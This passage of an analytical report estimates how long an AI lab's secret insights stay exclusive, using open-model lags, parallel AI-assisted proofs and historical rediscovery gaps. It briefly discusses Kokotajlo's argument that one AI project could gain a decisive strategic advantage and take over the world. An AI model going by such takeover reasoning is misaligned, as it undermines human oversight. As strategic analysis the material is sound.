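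The study provides little information about the laboratories whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's estimated factor is about 10, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.2 to 550. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. The compute figures for closed models are also estimates, taken from an outside website, although the main pattern holds without them.

The paper's main analysis also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the amount of compute they used when answering was unknown. With those models included, frontier progress looks less dependent on scale, though scale still matters most. The main result therefore leaves out the clearest known example of a secret method at the frontier.

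A developer effect also doesn't measure how long a secret lasts. It is an average over two and a half years, so a method that one company had for a year before everyone else did would appear partly in the remainder and partly as shared progress. The effect also includes advantages other than secret algorithms. Mertens and colleagues count better data and "teacher models" as part of it, so a company that trains small models on the outputs of a large one would look unusually efficient even if its methods were public.

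### What the lag between open and closed models measures

Another way to estimate leads is to measure how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match each new level of ability that closed models reach. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in May 2026, and had described it as roughly constant a month earlier.

Roughly four months also passed between o1-preview and R1. That doesn't mean rivals generally need about four months to rediscover a new method, because several other things can lengthen or shorten the lag.

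The largest cause of delay is unequal compute. Many developers of open models have about a tenth of the compute of the frontier laboratories. Effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, based on the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute is about ten months behind (log 10/log 15 = 0.85 years), even if it knows every method the leader knows.

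Copying then shortens the lag. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about four billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller model. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several times over, though it admits the evidence is patchy. A fourfold cut would recover about six months of the ten-month lag.

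That leaves a lag of about four months even with no difference in methods. A developer whose methods are a year behind could also show a four-month lag if it copies more or has more compute than these figures assume. Shlegeris similarly warns that open models probably rely on distillation, so their scores understate how far behind their developers' algorithms are.

Release dates distort the lag further. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. An open model that caught up four months after the release would have matched it about eleven months after OpenAI's employees could first use it. Some open models also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, which makes their developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

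How developers divide their compute is a better indication of how much work remains after the hints and the copying. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They evidently still have to discover for themselves much of what the leaders already know.

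## AI systems that reach the same mathematical results

In 2026, AI models began to solve open problems that strong mathematicians had failed to solve, and separate teams soon got the same results from them. We know more about these cases than about most research inside AI companies because mathematicians publish their proofs and often explain how they found them. The cases also raise the question of whether two teams that gave a problem to the same model made separate discoveries, a question that never came up with Newton and Leibniz.

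### Two teams and one model

In late July 2026, two papers that solved the same problem in quantum cryptography reached a preprint server on the same day. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote one, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the other. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ananth and Sahai submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. California time, and Ragavan followed 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Both papers credit the main ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

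Someone who intercepts an ordinary encrypted file can copy it, give the copies to two friends and wait for the key to leak. Both friends can then read the message. Unclonable encryption aims to prevent this by storing the message in a quantum state, since nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Cryptographers define its security through a game:

1. Alice encrypts a single bit, 0 or 1, as a quantum state.
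2. An adversary without the key splits the state into two parts in any way he likes, and gives one part to Bob and the other to Charlie.
3. Bob and Charlie learn the key but can't talk to each other.
4. The adversaries win if Bob and Charlie both name the right bit.

They can always win half the time, because the adversary can pass the whole state to Bob, who decrypts it, while Charlie guesses. A good scheme keeps their chance of winning very close to half.

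Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern version of the problem in 2019. Until July 2026, every solution had a drawback. Some relied on an idealised random function, and others needed keys that were quantum states. A scheme from March 2026 avoided both but took far too long to encrypt anything.

The three basic ways to measure a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, are called X, Y and Z, and each gives +1 or −1. In the new scheme, the key tells the receiver, for every qubit, to measure X, Y or Z or to ignore it. Alice prepares the qubits so that the results multiply to +1 if her message is 0 and to −1 if it is 1, and otherwise chooses the results at random. Suppose the key for three qubits is X, ignore, Z, and the message is 1. Alice might prepare the first qubit to give +1 and the third to give −1. The receiver measures both and multiplies the results to get −1. An adversary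 without the key doesn't know which measurements to make, and a wrong one destroys the information he needs.

Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that with n qubits the adversaries win with a probability of at most

½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

That is 51.6% for 10 qubits and 50.05% for 20.

In the proof, b and c are the chances that Bob and Charlie are right, and d is the chance that they disagree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so b + c is twice the chance that both are right, plus d. The chance that both are right is therefore (b + c − d)/2. If the adversary tosses a coin to decide who gets the state, and the other person guesses, b and c are both 75%, but d is 50%, so they win only half the time.

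The proof has to show that Bob and Charlie can't both do better than chance without disagreeing often enough to cancel the benefit. It relies on the fact that swapping the order of any two keys' measurements either changes nothing in the equations or reverses a sign, with each outcome about equally common. Averaged over all pairs of keys, the terms that would help Bob and Charlie at the same time nearly cancel.

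In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth and Sahai (2026) at first used half as many keys because they always measured X or Y on the first qubit. This gave a slightly weaker limit of 52.2% for 10 qubits. Ragavan calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical" except for one step, which the teams proved differently.

### How independent the two proofs were

Both efforts began with a talk earlier in July at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where Ragavan and Sahai heard the speaker describe the problem as open. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before without success, and was surprised that nobody had solved it.

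Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. It settled on the scheme fairly early, but its first proofs allowed the adversaries to win noticeably more than half the time. He pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and it found a complete proof in the sixth round. If every round lasted two hours, the model needed about twelve hours.

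Ananth and Sahai relied more on automation. They adapted a system from UCLA that makes models propose and criticise solutions, and drew on a prompt that OpenAI published on 9 July with its proof of another conjecture.

The submissions were 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, but the discoveries could have been further apart. Ragavan told Scientific American that the idea was two weeks and a day old. If Ananth and Sahai also started after the talk, the discoveries were at most about two weeks apart. The talk had given both teams nearly the same starting date, and a new model had just become available to everyone, much as the telescope had in 1609. The close finish is therefore weak evidence of how long a solution would have remained unique if only one team had heard the talk. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, since everybody has access to the model and researchers now try GPT first on any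 open problem they hear about.

The discoveries were independent by the definition used here. Neither paper was public when Yao-Ting Lin, a student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's, noticed the overlap and put the teams in touch. They have since merged their papers. But the same model did much of the work for both teams, so the case is closer to one mathematician solving a problem twice. It shows that the model could find the proof under quite different kinds of supervision, but how often it would succeed is unknown, because anyone else who heard the talk, tried the problem and failed had no reason to announce it.

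Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026) also came close. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, they studied a family of schemes that includes Ragavan's. They had the idea in May, before the talk, and used older chatbots for some of the work. They proved only partial security, for example against adversaries whose quantum systems are limited in size.

About a week after the first two papers, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026), in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, extended the result from a single bit to messages of any length. They report using no AI tools. They built on Ananth and Sahai's proof, so this was not an independent discovery, but it shows how quickly specialists could extend the result once that proof was public.

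Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered having seen a similar scheme, which Broadbent and several colleagues had published earlier in the year. Ananth and Sahai write that their construction "is not new", which seems too modest because the earlier scheme allowed far fewer keys. An adversary can always guess the key, measure with it and tell Bob and Charlie the result. If there are K keys, this wins with probability ½ + 1/(2K). The earlier scheme allows at most 41 keys on 20 qubits, so the adversaries can win at least 51.2% of the time. Ragavan's version has about a trillion keys and limits them to 50.05%. The proof needs a very large set of keys, although Ragavan notes that a small fraction of the possible keys would be enough. He says the proof gives no useful limit for the earlier scheme.

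Broadbent told Scientific American that in hindsight this was obvious to look into. The case illustrates Merton's claim that discoveries become likely once the ingredients are available. By July 2026 the problem was well known, a near miss had been published, and at least three groups were working on almost the same construction.

### Rival models and the unit distance conjecture

In the next case, competing companies used different models. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

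Erdős improved on this by choosing a different distance in the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. (One can swap the two numbers in each sum or change their signs.) Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still, and the total grows roughly as

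n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for almost eighty years most experts believed him.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

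Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. We can treat each point of Erdős's grid as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used larger number systems in which each number has many complex coordinates:

1. Choose a number system with f complex coordinates. Suitable numbers in it form a regular grid in a space of many dimensions.
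2. Find many numbers in the grid whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a grid point moves it by a distance of 1 in each coordinate.
3. Take the grid points inside a large box and keep only one coordinate of each. This flattens them onto an ordinary plane, where every pair that differed by one of the special numbers is exactly 1 apart.
4. Repeat with larger and larger f.

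Suppose each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of neighbours each point has at distance 1. With f coordinates there are 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours, and 2^f is about the 0.1 power of 1,000^f. The number of neighbours therefore grows as a fixed power of the number of points, which does not happen in Erdős's grid. The difficulty is keeping these proportions as f increases. Number theorists already had theorems guaranteeing that suitable systems exist, but few people working on the geometry knew them.

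Anthropic employees soon claimed that their company's Claude Mythos could also disprove the conjecture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas, who wrote on X that Mythos had a "cute, simple proof". Anthropic also published a version of the proof. Its staff had given the problem to isolated copies of Claude. One copy summarised the approaches they found and passed them to further copies to work on separately. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, although it reportedly also found OpenAI's solution.

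The results don't seem to be equally strong. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who had checked OpenAI's proof, called Mythos's result "a bit worse". A one-page disproof by L. Alpöge shows how a weaker result can still refute Erdős. Alpöge proved that for any constant C, some arrangements of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at unit distance. That refutes the conjecture as Erdős stated it in 1946, which Morrison sets out in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. But the extra term in the exponent could still shrink to zero as n grows, a possibility that OpenAI's result rules out. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a computer-checked version of Alpöge's disproof but doesn't mention Mythos.

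The difference matters only for extremely large n. With C = 1, for example, n^1.014 overtakes n^(1 + 1/log log n) only when n has more than 10³⁰ digits. The two theorems are functionally equivalent for deciding whether Erdős's grid was the best possible, but OpenAI's gives more information about how fast the true maximum grows.

### What Anthropic already knew

By the time Anthropic reported its result, OpenAI had published its proof, the mathematicians' commentary and a shortened record of the model's reasoning. The Claude copies may not have seen any of this, but the people running them knew that an AI model had solved this problem and that the conjecture was false.

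The British mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a way to value such knowledge in the commentary by Alon and colleagues. He proposes, roughly, to measure the difficulty of a proof as

2ᵏ + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let an expert find the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The first term appears because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities.

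Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. In principle this gives one bit of information, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thinks it gave more, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. If experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it was false would provide log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. His next hint is to generalise the best known construction. Another, which Sawin suggested, is to use a sequence of number systems with more and more dimensions. Gowers guesses that the complete list of hints would be fairly short.

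OpenAI's announcement therefore revealed the hint that most human experts lacked. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, makes a similar point in the commentary. Few people would have met all the conditions for finding the construction. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe that Erdős's grid was worth generalising and know the right number theory.

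The same hint is probably less useful to a company with plenty of computing power. It can tell half its agents to look for a proof and the other half to look for a counterexample, which at most doubles the computing required. By Gowers's formula, about a thousand parallel attempts can replace a ten-bit hint. Nobody had to single out the problem for OpenAI's model either, because the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. A rival working through the same public list could have found the counterexample without hearing of OpenAI's success.

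Douglas said the result was a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that existing models can make many discoveries that nobody has yet asked them to make. If he is right, Mythos may have been able to disprove the conjecture before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic was behind only because it hadn't tried the problem, or hadn't tried hard enough. But a success after the announcement can't establish this, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to claim that it was level with its competitor. The case shows that a rival with a different model could match the result within days of learning about it, but not how long OpenAI would have been the only one with the proof if it had said nothing.

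### When a model may have seen the answer

A model trained on much of the mathematical literature can produce a proof that looks new but isn't. Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia, its AI agent for mathematical research, correctly solved some supposedly open problems whose solutions had already been published. Aletheia may have found some of these solutions independently, and it may have reproduced the ideas behind others from its training data without any sign that it was doing so. Outsiders can't search the training data, and even the developer could miss a proof that appeared there in different words or notation.

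The scheme for unclonable encryption resembled a published one, so GPT-5.6 may have taken part of it from the same source on both occasions. As far as anyone knows, nobody had published a security proof, so it can't have taken that from a source. OpenAI's proof was already online, so Mythos may have drawn on it. Mythos's different route is decent evidence that it didn't simply copy the proof, but the report that it also found OpenAI's solution is much weaker evidence of independence.

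Blocking internet access only partly ensures that an AI system reaches a result independently. Claude's rerun of a result by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov on the sum-product problem was done with such a block. The problem asks how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. A block prevents a model from looking up a proof while it works, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training or any clues in the question. The person who chose the question may also already know that it has an answer.

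A cleaner test would use a model whose training ended before anyone had solved the problem. Researchers would hide the solved problem among unsolved ones, word all the questions neutrally and report every failed attempt. They could then estimate how often a second model finds the same result without a hint, and how much computing power it needs.

### How often models solve open problems

Failures are seldom reported, but Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős recorded them. It gave several models the same fixed budget on 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

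Astra's success rate was about 3%, with a 95% range from roughly 0.4% to 10%. No other model reproduced either solution. To solve problems at the edge of what the best model can do, a rival may therefore have to wait for a better model or spend much more on the current one. Ragavan's model, for example, needed six rounds and advice from an expert before it succeeded.

Two solved problems are too few to measure how often rivals would duplicate a result. A competitor with a 50% chance of solving each would miss both a quarter of the time. The test also used problems that had resisted earlier attempts, so it provides little evidence about easier questions that nobody has thought to ask.

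Together with the unclonable encryption papers, these results suggest that most of the delay comes before a model can solve the problem. Once a model can solve it, other teams with access to that model may need only days to reach the same result, provided they ask the same question. The delay between companies with different models is harder to estimate, because the best example, Mythos, had a hint.

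### Why AI research may be slower to duplicate

Proofs are unusually easy to check, so a team can let a model generate many bad ideas and keep the good one. Litt recalls that it didn't take him long to convince himself that OpenAI's solution was correct. Ragavan released a version of his main proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The Lean version of Alpöge's disproof took one working day to produce, with AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Harmonic sharing the work.

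Many ideas in AI research need an expensive experiment to test them. Suppose a team has to try 20 ideas, one after another, before it finds one that works. A person needs five days to develop each idea, and an AI system needs a tenth of a day. If checking each idea also takes a tenth of a day, AI cuts the search from 102 days to 4. If each check is a ten-day training run, AI cuts the search only from 300 days to 202. Running the experiments side by side would save time, but only for a company with enough chips.

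Small experiments cost less but can mislead. DeepSeek first tested its reinforcement learning formula on a small model and saw little sign of the gains that R1-Zero later made.

Researchers working on an open problem in mathematics also know what to look for. Ragavan and Sahai heard the same question at the same talk, and OpenAI took the unit distance problem from a well-known collection. A company that secretly discovers a better training method doesn't tell its rivals which question it has answered. AI companies all want cheaper and more capable models, but thousands of possible projects could serve that goal.

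Some AI research is closer to mathematics in these respects. An engineer who invents a faster way to run an existing model, such as speculative decoding, can quickly measure the speed and compare the outputs. Researchers can also see partial progress on many training problems, because a model's scores improve gradually, whereas an incomplete proof may be worth nothing. Rivals' AI systems are therefore most likely to duplicate an improvement as quickly as they duplicated these proofs if a team can test it in minutes.

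## What the cases share and what they imply for the length of a lead

The table lists the cases from the longest rediscovery gap to the shortest. It omits Britain's hydrogen bomb because British scientists probably worked out the idea from Soviet fallout.

| Case | Shared inputs | Who was searching | What the later discoverer knew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Malthus, Lyell, fieldwork in the tropics | Unknown, probably few | Darwin believed he had an answer | About 19 years |
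| Hydrogen bomb, France | Atomic bombs, powerful computers | One state programme | The weapon worked | 16 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, China | Atomic bombs, computers | One state programme | The weapon worked | Nearly 15 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The published DES cipher | Many | The designers were hiding something | About 14 years |
| Calculus | Published work on tangents and areas | A handful | The English were good at series | About 9 years |
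| Public-key cryptography | Number theory, computers | Very few | Nothing, as far as anyone can show | 1½ to 5 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | Atomic bombs, early American ideas from Fuchs | One state programme | The weapon worked | Under 3 years |
| Backpropagation | The chain rule | Few | Nothing | 1 to 4 years |
| Reasoning models | Large language models, reinforcement learning | Several laboratories | It worked, and the general approach | About a year |
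| Telephone | Apparatus for sending tones by wire | Several telegraph inventors | Bell was a rival | About 6 months |
| Speculative decoding | Earlier work on predicting several tokens | Unknown | Probably nothing | 64 days, by posting date |
| Variational autoencoders | Neural networks, probability theory | Unknown | Nothing | 27 days, by posting date |
| Unclonable encryption | The same talk and AI model | At least three groups | Nothing | Probably under 2 weeks |
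| Unit distance conjecture | A famous problem, existing number theory | Unknown | An AI model had disproved it | Days |

### Patterns and exceptions

The gaps under three months are poor evidence of how long a secret lasts, because the insights were soon published and rivals no longer had to discover them independently. Also, nobody can yet observe a long gap that began recently. If a laboratory hid an insight in 2024 and a rival finds it in 2038, the gap will be as long as that of differential cryptanalysis. The recent cases are therefore weak evidence that rediscovery has become faster.

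Gaps tend to be shorter when many people want the same thing, as with the telephone. Differential cryptanalysis is the clearest exception, because many people attacked DES for a decade without finding the technique. Public-key cryptography is also an exception, because only a handful of outsiders were interested, yet they needed less than five years to find it.

The gap also seems to shrink when a new input reaches everyone at about the same time. Computer networks did this for public-key cryptography, and a newly released AI model did it for unclonable encryption. Old inputs help much less. Malthus had been in print for forty years before Darwin used him, and control engineers had most of the mathematics of backpropagation a decade before Linnainmaa.

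Rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models and its unit distance result quickly, partly because they knew that these were possible. But China and France had good reason to believe from 1952 that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and China didn't find the two-stage idea until 1965, and France until 1967.

In both countries, as with calculus, most of the wait came before the later discoverers began serious work on the problem. Natural selection is the main exception, since Wallace worked on it for twelve years of the nineteen-year wait.

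Rival AI laboratories are already working hard on cheaper and more capable models, so if an insight obviously serves those goals, most of the delay before they seriously start looking for it has already passed. The lead from an unexpected kind of insight, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, may last longer.

### How long several insights last

The calculations from here on are this report's own. Let r be the average number of times a year that a rival would rediscover an undisclosed insight. If r stays constant, the lead from that insight lasts 1/r years on average. At r = 0.5, the chance of rediscovery within a year is 39% and the average lead is two years. Half of such leads would last less than 1.4 years, and a few would last much longer.

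Nobody has measured r for AI laboratories. The gaps for GCHQ's three discoveries and IBM's technique average about six years, which gives an r of 0.17. That average omits any secrets that nobody ever rediscovered, so the true rate was probably lower. The higher estimate for software flaws, 15–20% a year, corresponds to an r of 0.16 to 0.22. Rivals took about a year to rediscover OpenAI's reasoning method, which suggests an r near 1, but that is a single case, and OpenAI gave them a strong hint before the year was up. A value of 0.5 lies between these estimates and is only an illustration.

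A rival will usually need more than one insight. Suppose the leader has five, the rival needs them all, and r is 0.5 for each. If the rival can search for all five at once, it will find one of them after 0.4 years on average, because any of the five will do. The next takes 0.5 years, and the remaining three take 0.67, 1 and 2 years. In general, the mean wait for n insights is

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/r

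which is about 4.6 years for n = 5. If each insight depends on the one before, the rival has to find them in order, at two years each. The mean wait is then n/r, or 10 years.

The figure of 4.6 years applies if a rival can pursue all five insights at once, each as quickly as if it were the only one. A laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and chips would have to divide them among the five. If its speed on each insight is proportional to the effort it puts in, and it moves resources to the remaining insights after each success, the mean wait is 10 years again. Waiting for the last insight takes up two of the 4.6 years, so a rival that needed only four of the five, in any combination, would wait 2.6 years on average.

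The results depend heavily on r, as the next table shows. Its first row is close to the rate for ordinary scientific projects.

| r | Mean life of one insight | Chance that it lasts 3 years | Five insights, searched for at once | Five insights, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 years | 91% | 76 years | 167 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 55% | 11 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 22% | 4.6 years | 10 years |
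| 1 | 1 year | 5% | 2.3 years | 5 years |

### A leader that keeps discovering

Meanwhile the leader will go on making discoveries. If it finds g new insights a year and each stays exclusive for 1/r years on average, its stock of exclusive insights settles at

g/r

Similarly, if ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for two hours, about 20 people will be inside. With g = 10 and r = 0.5, the leader's exclusive insights level off at 20. Starting from none, it would have about 8 after one year, 13 after two and 18 after five.

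The leader's 20 exclusive insights amount to a lead of only two years. Once their number is steady, the rival rediscovers 10 insights a year, so it has as many as the leader had two years before. If the leader doubles its output to 20 a year, its exclusive insights double to 40. The rival then has twice as many to find, so it rediscovers 20 a year and is still two years behind.

A lead in insights is different from a lead in time, though the two are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI improved gradually and many projects took part. In his simple model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard an innovation, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The model leaves out rediscovery, so the project that hoards fastest gets steadily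 further ahead. With rediscovery, a project's stock of private insights levels off at g/r, where g is the rate at which it adds insights and r is the rate at which rivals rediscover each one.

Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a different mistake in his argument by treating a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time. He gave the example of a leader that makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from public research. If that leader finds 10 insights a year and 90 others become public, both sides gain 100 a year once the leader's stock of hoarded insights is steady. A stock of 20 is then a lead of about ten weeks, or a fifth of a year.

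Ten weeks is the better measure of the lead if any 20 new insights would make up for the 20 the rival lacks, because the rival would then reach the leader's present ability in that time. If the rival needs those particular insights, two years is the better measure, because that is the average wait for each one.

The rival may also have secrets. Suppose it finds 8 insights a year that the leader lacks, and the leader rediscovers them at the same rate of 0.5. The rival then has a stock of 16, so the leader is only four insights ahead overall. Leaving out public research, each side gains 18 insights a year from discovery and rediscovery, so a lead of four amounts to less than three months.

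### Where the assumptions fail

The rate r is unlikely to stay constant, because a new result can make others much easier to find. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that within a few days of OpenAI's unit distance result, related techniques had solved other important problems. Inspired by the unit distance result, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov soon disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

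*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this disproof with a model that was already public before the human proof appeared. An agent given the unit distance proof and instructed to disprove the sum-product conjecture in the same way succeeded in 7 of 8 independent trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The instruction also revealed that the conjecture was false and which method to use, far more than a rival would normally know. Still, once the unit distance proof was public, a rival that guessed the connection could probably have found the disproof within a few attempts.

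Something similar happened after Ananth and Sahai's proof of unclonable encryption. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) generalises the proof and lists two other groups that did so at about the same time. It also describes two concurrent papers, one by Coladangelo, Liu and Xie and the other by Ananth, that proved similar theorems connecting two definitions of security.

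Even a modest rise in r greatly shortens the time an insight is likely to stay secret. At a constant r of 0.1, an insight has even odds of staying secret for 6.9 years. If r starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 every year, the figure drops to 2.9 years. The formulas therefore overstate how long a secret lasts in a field where the prerequisites are accumulating quickly. They can also understate it, since a secret that has already lasted for years is probably one of the harder ones to find.

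The rate may also depend on who is ahead. *Is AI like disk drives*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites economic research by Reinganum (1983) and Lerner (1997) suggesting that firms behind the leader may innovate more. In the disk drive industry, a firm that reached the highest storage density could take customers from its competitors. The post raises only the possibility that AI companies behave the same way. If they do, r would rise as the leader pulled away, which would tend to shrink the lead.

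Counting insights also treats them as equally valuable. If each of the leader's 20 insights makes its compute 2% more effective, together they make it about 49% more effective (1.02²⁰ = 1.49). It would take about 35 such insights to match a single one that halves the compute needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and at that rate the 20 small insights equal about four months of progress. More rivals probably pursue the large gains, so a leader may lose an important secret within months even if it keeps minor ones for years.

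A rival can sometimes catch up without rediscovering an insight, either by finding a substitute or by using more compute. If it is as likely to find a substitute as the original, it will find one of them twice as fast, and an average lead of two years falls to one. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so three months of growth would offset a 49% advantage. This helps only a rival that can expand its compute faster than the leader.

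The estimates so far assume a single rival. If five rivals search independently, each with an r of 0.5, the first of them will find a given insight after about five months on average, and the chance that none finds it within a year is 8%. If all five have the same ideas and fail for the same reasons, they do no better than one rival, and that chance rises to 61%.

Real rivals are probably between these extremes, and shared AI models may make their searches more alike. If the leader and its rivals use the same model, the rivals are likely to find the leader's easier insights soon. But they may all overlook an idea that the model rarely suggests. If the leader finds such an idea some other way, its rivals could take a long time to find it too.

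There is some evidence that rivals using different companies' models can still arrive at the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. However, the researchers ran the system after OpenAI's result was public, so they knew there was something to find. They also describe the draft as "pursuing" the stronger bound, which is a weaker claim than having a verified proof.

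### How common long leads have been

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. They included the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can reach another continent, and the MIRV, a missile whose warheads can hit separate targets.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate lag |
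|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The hydrogen bomb's dates don't match its 36-month lag, because 1953 is when the Soviets tested a single-stage bomb, and the lag is about right for their two-stage test in 1955.

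Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. The six lags average about 26 months, which would give an r of 0.47 if we treated each one as the life of one secret. That is close to the illustrative 0.5 but doesn't confirm it, because the table covers whole projects and Bostrom notes that the followers often benefited from espionage and public information. He thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI because they need no new physical infrastructure, and gave public-key cryptography as his example.

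Kokotajlo guessed in 2019 that a one-year gap between the best and second-best project was normal in technology, especially for the rare projects with massive funding. While planning a follow-up, he asked online how common it was for a company or research project to be at least three years ahead of its nearest competitor. He excluded niche technologies that nobody else wanted to pursue, and said solid statistics would be the best answer.

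The replies gave examples rather than statistics. One person suggested Google's search engine, which they thought a competitor with unlimited money would need more than three years to copy. Another suggested Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, which had a head start on personal computing in the 1970s. A third warned that a project far ahead of its rivals is hard to distinguish from one moving in a direction nobody wants to follow. NASA could be called 50 years ahead in sending people to the Moon, but for most of that time nobody was seriously competing.

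In his later review, Kokotajlo called leads of 0.3 to 3 years "reasonably common". Bostrom's table is consistent with this, although three of its six lags are three years or longer. Both superpowers wanted all six technologies and could afford them, so these projects are a poor guide to how often a leader is three years ahead in technology generally.

### Why lags between products are not rediscovery gaps

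Bostrom's lags are the times between working technologies, and so is Google's lead in search. If a rival rediscovers the method without copying, the lag between the two products is

rediscovery gap + rival's building time − leader's building time

For the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the rediscovery gap was about 34 months. The Soviets took 22 months to get from the idea to a test and the Americans took 20, so the formula gives a lag of 36 months, as in Bostrom's table. The lag is close to the gap only because the two states took about the same time to build a bomb.

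In other cases the two numbers are far apart. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek in reasoning models was 130 days by release dates, but the rediscovery gap was about a year. GCHQ hardly used public-key cryptography, so comparing products would have put the outsiders ahead. The one-month lag in human spaceflight is the time between two long programmes reaching the same milestone, not how long either side would have needed to work out the other's rocket designs.

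Copying can also make a product lag much shorter than the rediscovery gap, as with open AI models. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build an atomic bomb despite having spies in the American project. The spies had supplied much of the design, so those four years are probably better evidence of how long it took to produce the fissile material and build the weapon than of how long the design would have stayed secret without them.

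If a rival has kept up by copying and the leak of information to it stops, the leader's lead could grow much longer than the earlier lags between their products.

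## Whether superintelligent research would change the pattern

Human researchers made nearly all the discoveries behind these estimates. A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could find new training methods much faster. Whether that would lengthen a lead depends largely on whether rivals also have a superintelligence. The table shows the leader's stock of exclusive insights, calculated as g/r, for the earlier example of 10 new insights a year (g) and a rediscovery rate (r) of 0.5, and then for research that is ten times as fast.

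| Who speeds up | Leader's new insights a year | r | Exclusive insights | Average life of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 years |
| Everyone | 100 | 5 | 20 | 10 weeks |
| Only the leader | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 2 years |
| Only the rival | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 weeks |

If all the projects speed up equally, the leader still has 20 exclusive insights but keeps each to itself for only about ten weeks. The rival is as far behind in ability as before, because ten weeks of research now produce what used to take two years. But people and governments don't speed up, so officials who had counted on a two-year lead to test a dangerous system, or to negotiate with another country, would have ten weeks.

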